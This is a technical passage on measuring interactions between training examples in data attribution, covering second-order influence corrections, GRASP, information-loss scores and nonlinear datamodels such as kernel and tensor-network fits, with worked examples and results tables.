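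In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of measurements about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If A, B and C have a large joint term, terms for fewer of those items, such as A and B, should be large too. In tests on a text task and an image-captioning task, dropping one item from a large interaction gave another large term more than 80% of the time on average. The items were parts of an input, so these tests do not establish that training examples follow the same pattern.

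For training data, ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Train models on random subsets and record each outcome.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.
3. Convert the trees into Walsh coefficients and keep the largest ones. About 200 were enough in the text and image tests.
4. Refit the remaining coefficients to the recorded outcomes by regression, if this improves predictions on held-out data.

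The conversion in step 3 is exact. For example, a tree that predicts 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise can split first on A and then, where A is present, on B. At each split, the item's coefficient is half the difference between the two branches, and the constant is their average. The B split gives ½ + ½x_B, where x_B is +1 if B is present and −1 if it is absent. Combining this with the 0 predicted where A is absent gives ¼ + ¼x_A + ¼x_B + ¼x_Ax_B, where the last term is the interaction.

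Trees find an interaction only if the first split improves the fit. If A helps without B and does equal harm with B, splitting on A alone does not improve the fit, so trees can miss the interaction, just as screening by single effects can. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees perform poorly when the large interactions have no large lower-order terms.

Butler and colleagues tried the method on a real training set, CIFAR-10. They reused the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained, took the margin as the outcome, and analysed 60 test images, six from each class. The redundant groups consisted of very similar training images. The complementary groups, which they call synergistic, included images from different classes that seemed to help define the boundary between those classes.

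The evidence consists of pictures of the strongest interactions. Butler and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these fits and did not retrain without the images they identified. They acknowledge that their rule for labelling a group as redundant or synergistic is approximate. One group labelled synergistic, for a test image of a frog, contains redundant pictures of birds.

The number of runs is another reason for caution. When Butler and colleagues tested the method's accuracy, they used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n measurements for n items. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, even the lower figure would require about 1.6 million training runs, five times as many as they had. The case study shows that the method can find plausible interactions in existing runs, but it doesn't show how many of them are real or how many the method missed.

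### What STRIDE recovers

*STRIDE* also uses sparse recovery, but only for additive effects. It avoids retraining by learning a small adjustment to a fixed model's internal activations for each of K subsets of the training data. Each adjustment is meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. Applying all K adjustments to a test example gives K changes in loss, which form a vector y. The method then looks for a list of example scores w that satisfies

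y ≈ Mw

where M records which examples are in which subsets. A penalty on the size of the scores pushes most of them to zero. In the largest experiment, this produced scores for 11.4 million examples from 1,000 subsets.

The equation has no terms for pairs. Training the adjustments also penalizes departures from additivity, which suppresses interactions before the method estimates any scores. A good additive fit to these simulated changes would therefore not show that the examples act independently. On pre-training data, the LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18 for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, which was higher than for the competing methods but still low.

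The obvious extension is to add a column to M for each pair of examples. The theory suggests that for 25,000 documents this would take only modestly more subsets. However, small subsets contain few pairs. If each example were in 12 of 1,000 subsets, a given pair would appear together in only 0.14 subsets on average, so most pairs would never appear together. The extension remains a proposal, and it would need larger subsets and adjustments trained without the additivity penalty.

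### Confirming the candidates

A search that picks the largest of many estimates tends to exaggerate them, because some passed the threshold partly by chance. Fu and colleagues checked for this by splitting their participants in half and searching only the first half. The three interactions that passed the threshold all replicated in the second half. With training data, one can run the same check by training new models.

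Suppose a search produces 20 candidate pairs. Testing only these pairs on new runs raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025, which requires an estimate about three standard errors from zero. With ten runs in each of the four conditions and the same seed noise as in the earlier example, the standard error is again 0.19 in log-odds, so the test would confirm an interaction of 0.6 about half the time. The 20 pairs can share the ten runs on the full data, so the whole check takes 610 runs.

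These new runs should use the background that matters for the decision, which may not be the random halves used in the search. For example, someone who plans to delete two documents from a finished dataset should keep all the other documents in the confirming runs.

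## Adding pairwise terms to influence scores

A search that relies on retraining can take thousands of runs, whereas an influence function needs only one trained model. Its scores are additive because it uses two linear approximations, one for how removing data shifts the parameters and one for how that shift changes the target. Earlier examples showed the error from each approximation separately. The error came from the parameter step when five 0s were removed from ten numbers, and from the target step when the target was a squared distance. Including the next term in either approximation gives an estimate of how examples interact, still without retraining.

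### Curvature in the parameter shift

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, expand the parameter shift to second order. They also keep the total weight of the data constant, so removing a group gives the remaining examples more weight. Let p be the group's share of the N training examples, gⱼ the loss gradient of example j, Cᵢ the Hessian of example i's own loss, and H the average Hessian over all the data. The estimated shift after removing the group is

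θ′ − θ ≈ 1/(1 − p)² × [(1 − 2p)(1/N) Σⱼ H⁻¹gⱼ + (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ H⁻¹CᵢH⁻¹gⱼ]

The single sum is the usual influence estimate. The double sum combines the curvature of one removed example with the gradient of another. Removing example i reduces the curvature of the loss, so removing example j moves the parameters further. The derivation omits the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for squared error.

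For the five 0s, the formula gives the correct shift of 1.00, while the influence estimate is 0.50. The formula is less accurate when a group supplies much more than its share of the curvature. If 10% of the data supplies half of the curvature in the relevant direction and the loss is quadratic, the actual shift is twice the influence estimate, but the formula gives only 1.6 times the estimate.

Basu and colleagues tested the correction by retraining logistic regressions without groups of up to 60% of the data. On handwritten digits, when they removed more than 36% of the data at random, the correction almost always raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects by more than 40%. When the removed group came from a single class, the correlation rose by at least 15% at every group size. For a small neural network, neither the original nor the corrected estimates correlated significantly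 with the effects measured by retraining.

A Newton step replaces H with the Hessian of the remaining data, which accounts for all the removed curvature at once but requires a new matrix inversion for every group. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) instead calculate the Newton step for each example separately and add the results. In logistic regression, this means multiplying each influence score by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ measures the example's share of the curvature. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data in five classification tasks. The rescaled sums were close to the actual effects in almost every case, while ordinary influence sums were usually too small.

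Because the rescaled scores are still additive, much of the original error must have come from inaccurate scores for single examples, not interactions. This is most likely when a model has many parameters relative to its data. One of the datasets had 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, so a single example could supply much of the curvature in some direction. The accuracy guarantee that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove requires the curvature of different examples to overlap very little, so it doesn't cover near-copies. For the five 0s, the rescaled scores add up to 0.56, while the full Newton step gives the correct 1.00.

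In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) use a similar correction for neural networks. They divide a group into clusters of examples with similar estimated parameter shifts, then adjust how far the parameters move along each cluster's shift to account for the removed curvature. On three image datasets, this predicted changes in loss better than the plain sum. However, they compared the predictions with a theoretical response that keeps the model close to its original outputs and parameters, not with retrained models.

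### Curvature in the target

Heo and colleagues keep the linear estimate of the parameter shift and expand the target to second order:

f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

- S is the group of examples to remove.
- uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ is N times the estimated parameter shift from removing example i.
- u_S is the sum of uᵢ over the group.
- ∇f and H_f are the gradient and Hessian of the target f at the trained parameters. H is still the Hessian of the training loss.

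The first term is the ordinary influence estimate. The second is the correction, which splits into a contribution κ(a,b) = u_aᵀH_f u_b for every ordered pair of examples in the group, including self terms such as κ(a,a), which depend on one example and add up. Each pair of different examples appears twice, so their estimated interaction is κ(a,b)/N². This estimate is in the units of f and approximates the double difference when all the other data are present. If f is a loss, a positive κ means the examples are redundant, and a negative κ means they are complementary.

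Suppose a model has two parameters, the target loss has gradient (4, 0), and H_f is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. Removing example A or its near-copy B shifts the parameters by (0.1, 0.2), while removing C shifts them by (0.1, −0.2). These shifts already include the factor 1/N.

| | A and B (aligned) | A and C (opposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined shift | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0) |
| Sum of ordinary influence estimates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
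| Self terms | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Interaction, κ/N² | +0.17 | −0.15 |
| Estimated rise in loss if both are removed | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Estimated fall in loss if both are added again | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The ordinary estimate is 0.80 for both pairs. With the correction, removing any one example raises the loss by an estimated 0.485, so two separate removals would add up to 0.97. Removing A and B together raises the loss by more than that, because neither is left to replace the other, while removing A and C together raises it by less. Adding examples to the full dataset reverses the sign of the ordinary influence but not of the correction. Extra copies of A and B therefore reduce the loss by less than 0.63, the sum of their separate effects, and extra copies of A and C reduce it by more.

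This correction gives the right answer of 0.04 for the squared-distance example. It changes nothing for the ten numbers, because the target is linear and H_f is zero. The two kinds of correction therefore fix different errors.

The formula for a group's score uses only the total shift u_S, so there is no need to calculate every κ. H_f still takes a lot of computation for a large model. *OPUS* (2026), a method for selecting pretraining data, replaces it with the identity matrix, which treats every direction in parameter space as equally curved. This can reverse the sign of an interaction. For shifts of (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.2), the identity matrix gives +0.05, whereas the H_f in the example gives −0.07. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes a way to calculate pairwise terms with the Hessian during training, using one extra backward pass per step.

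### Similar examples with the same or different labels

For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive a simple formula:

κ(a,b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) × x_aᵀMx_b

Here x is an example's input, y is its label (0 or 1), σ is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1, and M = H⁻¹H_fH⁻¹. The first two factors are the model's prediction errors, and the last measures how similar the inputs are in the directions that matter to the target.

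Suppose two similar inputs each have a predicted probability of 0.7. If both labels are 1, both errors are −0.3 and their product is +0.09. The examples are redundant because similar inputs with the same label provide overlapping evidence. If one label is 0 instead, that example's error is +0.7 and the product is −0.21. The examples are then complementary because similar inputs with different labels help locate the boundary between the classes.

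A version of the formula applies to neural networks, with the gradient of the model's output in place of the input. In three image classifiers, including a ResNet, the class pairings with the highest average κ paired a class with itself, and those with the lowest paired different classes whose images look similar. Retraining results in Butler and colleagues' case study of CIFAR-10 suggested a similar pattern. The rule does not always hold, because a neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, and alignment in those directions makes κ smaller.

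### Tests against group retraining

Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model. Four used image classifiers, and two used small regression networks, one predicting concrete strength and the other the severity of Parkinson's disease. For each combination, they chose 50 groups of training examples, retrained the model from scratch without each group, and measured the change in average test loss. Each group consisted of a random training example and its 399 nearest neighbours, judged by the model's outputs, except in the small concrete dataset, where groups had 100 examples.

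The corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than ordinary influence. Ordinary influence did well on handwritten digits, but its correlation was close to zero in the harder cases. TRAK and TracIn performed about as well as ordinary influence.

The older correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable. Adding it to the new estimate either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to non-convex training, in which the best parameters need not change smoothly as the data weights change. The target is usually a smooth function of the parameters, so expanding it is safer.

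The choice of groups favoured the new correction. A group of 400 examples has 79,800 pairs, and if the examples are similar, most of their interactions have the same sign and add up to a large total. In a random group, more of the interactions would cancel. Groups of similar examples are still a useful test, because people often want to remove all the data on one topic. But the results do not show how much the correction helps for other groups, or whether the predicted effects are the right size.

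### Choosing fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B

Heo and colleagues also used the correction to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their method selects one example at a time, picking the one with the best estimated effect after a penalty for overlap with those already selected. For each of seven tasks, it selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000. They then fine-tuned the original model on these examples and averaged the results over five seeds.

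The last column of the table gives the best result from three other methods. LESS compares the gradients of training and target examples, while RDS+ and NV-Embed find training examples whose internal representations resemble those of the target task.

| Task | Random | Additive influence | With pairwise terms | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 | 58.44 (RDS+) |
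| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 | 24.65 (RDS+) |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 | 90.11 (LESS) |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 | 62.11 (LESS) |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 | 77.40 (LESS) |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 | 71.75 (NV-Embed) |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 | 76.73 (LESS) |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 | 61.82 (NV-Embed) |

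Selecting examples with the pairwise terms beat random selection on every task, but other methods did better on GSM8K and ECQA. Half of the 9.5-point average advantage over additive influence came from GSM8K, where additive influence did far worse than random selection. Both influence methods took roughly 31 GPU-hours, and selecting examples one at a time with the pairwise terms added only about 50 seconds per task.

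These scores do not test whether κ is accurate, because any penalty for choosing near-copies might also have helped. Smaller experiments do suggest that additive influence performed poorly because it chose redundant examples. On two image datasets, the small subsets it chose came mostly from a few classes and produced worse models than random subsets did. Adding the pairwise terms made the mix of classes as varied as in a random sample.

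### GRASP's penalty on aligned updates

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, derive a related penalty from a bound. Suppose training on a group moves the parameters by −η Σᵢ uᵢ, where η is the step size, and the slope of the target loss never changes faster than a rate β. Then

fall in loss ≥ η Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ − (βη²/2) ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖²

Expanding the squared length gives a term for each pair of examples, which is a penalty if their updates point the same way and a bonus if they point in opposite directions. The formula resembles Heo and colleagues' formula, with β times the identity matrix in place of H_f. However, it gives a lower bound on the improvement from a single step, not an estimate of what full training would achieve.

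Calculating the updates for a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so GRASP uses compressed summaries of the model's last hidden layer and its prediction errors. It tunes the weight of each part of the score on development tasks, so the size of the penalty is not derived from the target's curvature.

Min and colleagues tested GRASP by retraining a 50-million-parameter language model on many subsets of web text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results, averaged over five benchmarks, was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. They also tested parts of the method separately:

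| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Additive scores only | 0.086 |
| Additive scores and self terms | 0.187 |
| Pair terms only | 0.246 |
| Pair similarities shuffled among pairs | 0.237 |
| Full GRASP | 0.360 |

The self terms are additive, so they improve the predictions without modelling any interactions. Shuffling assigns the same similarity values to the wrong pairs, which lowers the correlation from 0.360 to 0.237. Knowing which examples overlap therefore helps, but it accounts for only part of the improvement over additive scores.

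The benefit of adding pairwise terms also depends on how much data is removed. On a science benchmark, when models trained on 20% of the data, the correlation was −0.292 for the additive scores and 0.516 for GRASP. When they trained on 99%, it was 0.210 for both. If each example is omitted with probability q, the expected total of the self terms is proportional to q and the expected total of the pair terms is proportional to q², so pairs matter little when q is 1%.

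In a larger test, Min and colleagues used GRASP to choose pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model. Its loss on held-out web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 for random selection. This result suggests the method can be useful at a larger scale, but the experiment did not test predictions for individual subsets.

### Measuring lost information

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* proposes a score based on uncertainty, which is not limited to pairs. It measures how much more uncertain a prediction would become without a group of training examples. The method approximates the network near its trained parameters by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. The information lost by removing a group S is

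½ ln(variance without S / variance with all the data)

Suppose a prediction has variance 1 with no data, and two identical training examples each measure the predicted quantity directly, with noise variance 0.1. The prediction's variance is 1/11 with one example and 1/21 with both. Removing one of the two examples loses 0.32 nats of information (nats are units based on natural logarithms). Removing both loses 1.52 nats, more than twice as much, so the score reflects the redundancy of the copies.

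The paper also defines a score that takes less compute, information gain, which measures how much a group would reduce uncertainty if it were the only training data. Adding the best example at each step always achieves at least 63% of the highest possible information gain.

In one experiment, a small pattern was added to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and their labels were changed, so that the pattern caused misclassifications. The task was to find the 50 training images responsible for each misclassified test image. Information loss found all of them, while an EK-FAC influence function found 6% and TRAK found 1%. However, simply comparing the model's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so this task does not require modeling interactions.

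Another experiment used each method to select 500 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new model on only those images. Accuracy was 35.3% with information gain, 30.8% with random selection, 23.2% with EK-FAC and 15.7% with TRAK. Much of the difference came from class imbalance. Requiring equal numbers from each class substantially improved the influence methods, although information gain remained ahead.

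Unlike κ, these scores measure variance without using the training labels. They can show that an example reduces uncertainty, but not whether it moves the prediction in a helpful or harmful direction.

### What a local expansion misses

The corrections based on expansions are most reliable when removing data changes the model only slightly. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving the correct answer are 6, and removing a group lowers them to −4, which raises the loss by 4.02. A second-order expansion of the loss around the original model predicts a rise of only 0.15, even if it uses the exact change in log-odds, because the loss is almost flat where the expansion starts. Predicting the change in log-odds instead of the loss would avoid this particular error.

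Redundant examples that the model has learned well are especially hard to detect. If a logistic regression gives the correct labels of two copies a probability of 0.99 each, the product of their errors in the formula for κ is only 0.0001. The inverse Hessian can partly compensate because it is large in directions where the training loss is flat, but researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, which limits this compensation.

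Other approximations also affect κ. For neural networks, Heo and colleagues ignore curvature between layers, and for Llama they also compress the gradients. Their results on two image datasets changed little when they varied the constant added to the diagonal from 0.005 to 0.1, but that does not test the other approximations.

Pairwise terms cannot represent interactions among three or more examples. If any one of three copies is enough to teach a fact, removing one or two of them changes nothing. All single and pairwise effects measured from the full dataset are therefore zero, and the loss of the fact when all three are removed is entirely a three-way interaction. A local expansion may also miss that two sets of new data would together teach the model a new skill, because the current model's gradients may contain no sign of it.

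An alternative is to learn how groups of training examples affect a model from many actual training runs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 small fine-tuning runs to train such a method, AirRep, in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. AirRep weights each example by its relevance to the target compared with the rest of the group, so a group's score need not equal the sum of its members' individual scores. Its average LDS was 0.26 on four datasets it was not trained on, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method.

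## Fitting a model of joint effects from retraining runs

Pairwise corrections to influence scores describe small changes to a model trained on all the data. A nonlinear datamodel learns instead from retraining on many different subsets, so it can cover a much wider range of training sets and interactions among any number of items. The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the training data into units, such as sources or topics.
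2. Draw random subsets of the units.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the outcome.
4. Fit a function that predicts the outcome from which units were present, using some of the runs (validation runs) only to choose its settings.
5. Test the function on subsets that played no part in step 4.
6. Use the function in place of v(S) to calculate interactions.

Step 6 takes almost no compute because the interaction between A and B in any background is a double difference of the predictions for four subsets, and none of those subsets needs its own retraining run.

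Heidari and colleagues applied this procedure to a version of their chained-addition task with 24 removable groups of data and ten different chains. In each chain, two of the three additions depend on the removable groups, and three interchangeable groups teach each of those additions. The outcome for a chain is the average log-probability of the correct final answer. They trained a small transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 random subsets of the groups, or 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible subsets.

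Predicting outcomes for subsets without a retraining run requires an assumption about the outcome function, because the full expansion has as many coefficients as there are subsets. For 24 groups, these include 24 single-group terms, 276 pair terms and 2,024 three-way terms. Polynomial datamodels assume that only a few groups interact at once, kernel datamodels assume that similar subsets have similar outcomes, and tensor network datamodels assume that a few products can describe the whole function. Another option is the boosted trees in ProxySPEX, which work best when large interactions also have large lower-order terms.

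### Few items per interaction

A polynomial datamodel keeps every term up to a chosen interaction degree and drops the rest. For 24 groups, counting the constant, a quadratic model has 301 coefficients, a cubic model has 2,325, and a model with all terms of up to six groups has 190,051.

A ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients, makes it possible to fit more coefficients than there are runs, but it shrinks real interactions along with the noise. A sparse polynomial model instead keeps a limited number of terms, adding them one at a time according to how much each improves the fit.

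### Similar subsets, similar outcomes

A kernel datamodel predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes of the retrained subsets, with more weight on those that resemble it. Zhang and colleagues measure the similarity of two subsets with a radial basis function:

k(S, S′) = exp(−γ × number of units in which S and S′ differ)

With γ = 0.1, two subsets that differ in one unit have a similarity of 0.90, and two that differ in 12 units have a similarity of 0.30. After m training runs, the prediction is

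predicted v(S) = θ₁k(S₁, S) + θ₂k(S₂, S) + … + θₘk(Sₘ, S)

Let K be the matrix of similarities between the subsets used for retraining, F the vector of their outcomes, I the identity matrix and λ the strength of a penalty against overfitting. The weights are then θ = (K + λI)⁻¹F.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a function of this form can match any outcome function exactly, so the kernel allows high-order interactions, but it penalizes them more heavily. In the Walsh expansion, each extra item in a term multiplies the penalty on its squared coefficient by 1/tanh(γ/2), or about 20 when γ = 0.1. A three-way term therefore needs much stronger support from the data than a single-item effect does.

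A similar approach works in genetics. *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes* presents models, closely related to kernel regression, that include interactions of every order and predict the traits of unseen yeast genotypes well. In these models, mutations can differ in how much they alter the effects of other mutations. A kernel for training data could let units differ in the same way by giving each one its own γ.

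Zhang and colleagues compared several datamodels on the same subsets. The table gives the datamodels' prediction errors for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic.

| Datamodel | CIFAR-10 | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Additive, with a ridge penalty | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Cubic | 2.7 | 3.3 |
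| Kernel | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The additive model with a penalty (second row) has no interactions either, yet it accounts for most of the improvement from 4.6 to 1.5 on modular arithmetic, so most of the kernel's advantage there probably comes from the penalty. The datamodels had 25 groups and only 40 subsets to learn from, so an unpenalised fit would have been noisy. On CIFAR-10, the additive model with a penalty did only slightly better than the linear one, so the results there are better evidence that nonlinear terms helped.

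The kernel also ranked unseen subsets better than a linear datamodel did. The LDS rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on a second arithmetic task and from 0.76 to 0.80 on robot manipulation. In two experiments on choosing examples for a language model's prompt, it rose from 0.33 to 0.37 and from 0.43 to 0.54. These gains are fairly small, and the arithmetic experiments had only ten subsets left for testing.

### Estimating outcomes without retraining

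To avoid training a model on every subset, Zhang and colleagues start from one existing model, such as a pretrained network, and assume that its outputs change linearly with its parameters. They compute the model's outputs and gradients for all the examples once and compress the gradients by random projection. For each subset, they then use a regression on the gradients to find the parameter shift that would minimise the training loss under the linear assumption, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor. They apply the same shift to the test examples to estimate the outcome.

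The estimates can still contain interactions because the best shift for two groups of data together is generally not the sum of the best shifts for each, even if the outputs are linear in the parameters.

The linear approximation had an average relative error between 0.4% and 2.4% across four kinds of task. Errors of that size matter more for interactions than for single predictions. If four losses are each about 2.0 and each estimate is off by 1%, their double difference can be off by as much as 0.08, which may be larger than the interaction. Like the local expansions of influence scores, the approximation may also miss skills that a network has not yet developed.

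### Interaction degree and tensor rank

The outcomes for all 2²⁴ subsets form an array, or tensor, with 24 dimensions and two positions along each dimension, one for absence and one for presence. A tensor network describes such an array with far fewer numbers. The simplest kind, a CP decomposition, is a sum of R products, each with one factor per unit:

predicted v(S) = Σᵣ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) … (αᵣ_d + βᵣ_d z_d)

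A function's CP rank is the smallest R that reproduces it exactly. Each factor has two parameters, so a model with four products and 24 groups has 192 parameters. Multiplying out a single product can give terms of every degree, so a low rank does not limit the interaction degree.

Heidari and colleagues prove that this suits questions that depend on several facts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if its training set contains all k groups that teach the necessary facts. The outcome is then z₁z₂…z_k, a single product with interaction degree k. Longer chains of reasoning raise the degree without adding products. The average accuracy on m such questions can be written with at most m products.

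The effect of interchangeable sources also has a compact expression. The formula 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z_n) equals 1 if at least one of n sources is present, and it takes two products for any n. But the number of products doubles with each additional fact that has interchangeable sources.

The earlier example with four groups shows how this works. The model succeeds if it has C, D and at least one of A and B, so

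v = z_C z_D − (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B) z_C z_D

| | Factor for A | Factor for B | Factor for C | Factor for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 1 | 1 | z_C | z_D |
| Product 2 | −(1 − z_A) | 1 − z_B | z_C | z_D |

If only C and D are present, the products are 1 and −1, and the outcome is 0. Adding A makes the second product 0, so the outcome becomes 1. The interaction degree is four, but the CP rank is only two.

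We can calculate the interaction between A and B by replacing each of their factors with the amount it changes when that group is added. Product 1 contributes nothing because its factors for A and B never change. In product 2, the changes are +1 for A and −1 for B, so the interaction is −z_C z_D, which is −1 if both C and D are present and 0 otherwise. If each is present with probability t, the average interaction is −t², as in the earlier table. The same method works for 24 groups without going through millions of backgrounds.

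A tensor train is another kind of tensor network. It has a small matrix for each unit, with entries that depend on whether the unit is present, and multiplying the matrices in order gives the prediction. The size of the matrices depends on how much information about earlier units affects the contribution of later ones. If interchangeable groups are adjacent, 2 × 2 matrices are enough for a question with any number of facts. If the ordering splits n sets of interchangeable groups at the same point, the matrices need 2ⁿ rows or columns there. Choosing a good ordering therefore requires some knowledge of which groups are related. The 24-group experiment used validation runs to choose between a shuffled order and one based on the known structure of the task, but nobody would know that structure for ordinary web text.

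### Results on the 24-group task

The table gives errors on 256 unseen subsets, divided by the variance of the outcomes, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1. Every datamodel also included a curve for the number of groups present, and the first row gives the error of that curve alone. The last column covers fits to 1,024 runs and gives errors in predicting what happens when all three groups that teach one addition are removed from the full training set.

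| Datamodel | 256 runs | 512 runs | 1,024 runs | Joint removal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.972 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.70 |
| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Cubic | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Sparse cubic | 0.859 | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network (CP) | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
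| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Both tensor models predicted better with 512 runs than any other model did with 1,024. The linear model hardly improved beyond 512 runs because its error came mostly from the interactions it left out.

The cubic model's error of 0.510 at 512 runs, by contrast, probably comes mainly from having too many coefficients to estimate. In an idealised version of the task, a chain succeeds exactly when at least one group is present for each of its two additions. The interaction degree is six, but if each group is present half the time, single effects explain 40% of the variance, pairs another 41% and three-way terms 16%, so a cubic model could be nearly perfect with enough data. The tensor models' advantage on random subsets likewise seems to come more from needing few parameters than from including interactions of four or more groups.

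The joint removals are a harder test because the datamodels had to extrapolate. These removals leave 21 of the 24 groups in place, and a random half of the data contains 21 or more only 0.014% of the time. The sparse cubic model did worse than the curve for the number of groups, even though its error on random subsets was fairly low.

Not every low-rank model helped. A third kind of tensor network, which arranges the groups in a tree, had an error of 0.850 at 512 runs, higher than the linear model's.

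### Results on less artificial tasks

Heidari and colleagues got the large gains on a task they built to contain strong interactions of the kind that tensor networks represent compactly. The gains in their other experiments were smaller or less consistent.

The Sport–Music experiment fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on documents about five pairings of a sport with music. Each half of a pairing was one removable group, for ten groups in total. The 96 fine-tuning runs covered 88 different subsets. On unseen subsets, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.579 for a linear datamodel, 0.565 for a quadratic one and 0.668 for a CP model with five products. Averaging several CP models with different ranks raised R² to 0.734. These figures are averages over 15 ways of splitting the same runs. The CP model's R² had a standard deviation of 0.084 across the splits, so its gain over the linear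 model is uncertain. The strongest interactions in the CP model included four of the five expected pairs, as did those in the quadratic model.

For AG News, a news classification dataset, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on every subset of eight groups of training examples. They then estimated each group's Shapley value from 128 of the 256 subsets. The median relative error was 0.356 for the linear datamodel, 0.329 for the tensor train, and 0.123 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly. When they combined results from different numbers of runs, the polynomial and kernel models did better than the tensor networks.

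A separate AG News experiment had much larger gains. With 128 runs, the normalised error fell from 0.522 for a linear datamodel to 0.041 for a tensor train. But the classifier was naive Bayes, which just counts words, so this is weak evidence about neural networks. Another experiment trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal representations, and three of the ten groups had wrong labels. The kernel estimated Shapley values with an error of 0.010, compared with 0.055 for the tensor train and 0.068 for the linear model.

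### Recovering the interactions themselves

A datamodel can predict outcomes fairly well and still identify the wrong interactions. Heidari and colleagues tested this on a 12-group task in which each chain needs three facts and two groups teach each fact, so eight of the 220 possible triples contain one group for every fact. They ranked all the triples by predicted three-way interaction and measured average precision, which is 1 if those eight all come first.

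With 160 new runs, the tensor train scored 0.762, the cubic model 0.318 and the kernel 0.089. But the kernel and cubic models were slightly better than the tensor train at finding four groups that together taught all three facts. With 64 runs, the cubic model also ranked interactions slightly better than the tensor train (0.200 compared with 0.173).

Converting a nonlinear datamodel back into a list of scores loses much of its benefit. Suppose success requires at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. Each of the four groups has a Shapley value of ¼, so the scores of any two groups add up to ½, but four of the six pairs succeed and two (A with B, and C with D) fail. In an experiment with eight groups, the kernel's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual outcomes, while sums of its Shapley values had a correlation of 0.386. Predictions for groups should therefore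 come from the fitted function.

### Sample sizes in genetics

Geneticists fit the same kinds of models to predict traits from genotypes, often with far more data. Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) compares a neural network with linear regression in simulations of 1,000 to a million individuals. The network began to capture interactions when the number of individuals reached about 20% of the number of possible pairs of variants. It captured most of them only when individuals outnumbered pairs.

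If the same rule held for training data, 24 groups would need about 55 runs to gain anything from a nonlinear model and more than 276 to capture most of the interactions. For 100 groups, these figures are about 1,000 and 5,000. Estimating most of the interactions among 100 groups well enough to predict outcomes would therefore take more runs than detecting a single large one, since 2,000 runs give an even chance of finding one that explains 1% of the variance left over by single effects.

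Irrelevant variants made the task much harder. With 10,000 individuals and 100 variants that affected the trait, the network clearly beat linear regression. Adding 650 variants with no effect removed that advantage. Discarding variants with small linear effects before fitting the network restored part of it, but would also discard variants that matter only in combination. With more than 5,000 variants, discarding did not help. Arcadia Science calls the results "almost certainly liberal" because the simulated traits had almost no measurement noise. Seed noise would likewise increase the number of training runs needed.

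Simulations in *Deep learning captures the effect of epistasis in multifactorial diseases* were less encouraging. None of the neural networks learned enough from 20 samples per variant, and it took 1,000 per variant for all the nonlinear models to work satisfactorily. For 24 groups, those ratios correspond to 480 and 24,000 runs. The tensor models' success with 512 runs shows how much a suitable assumption about the interactions can reduce the number of runs needed.

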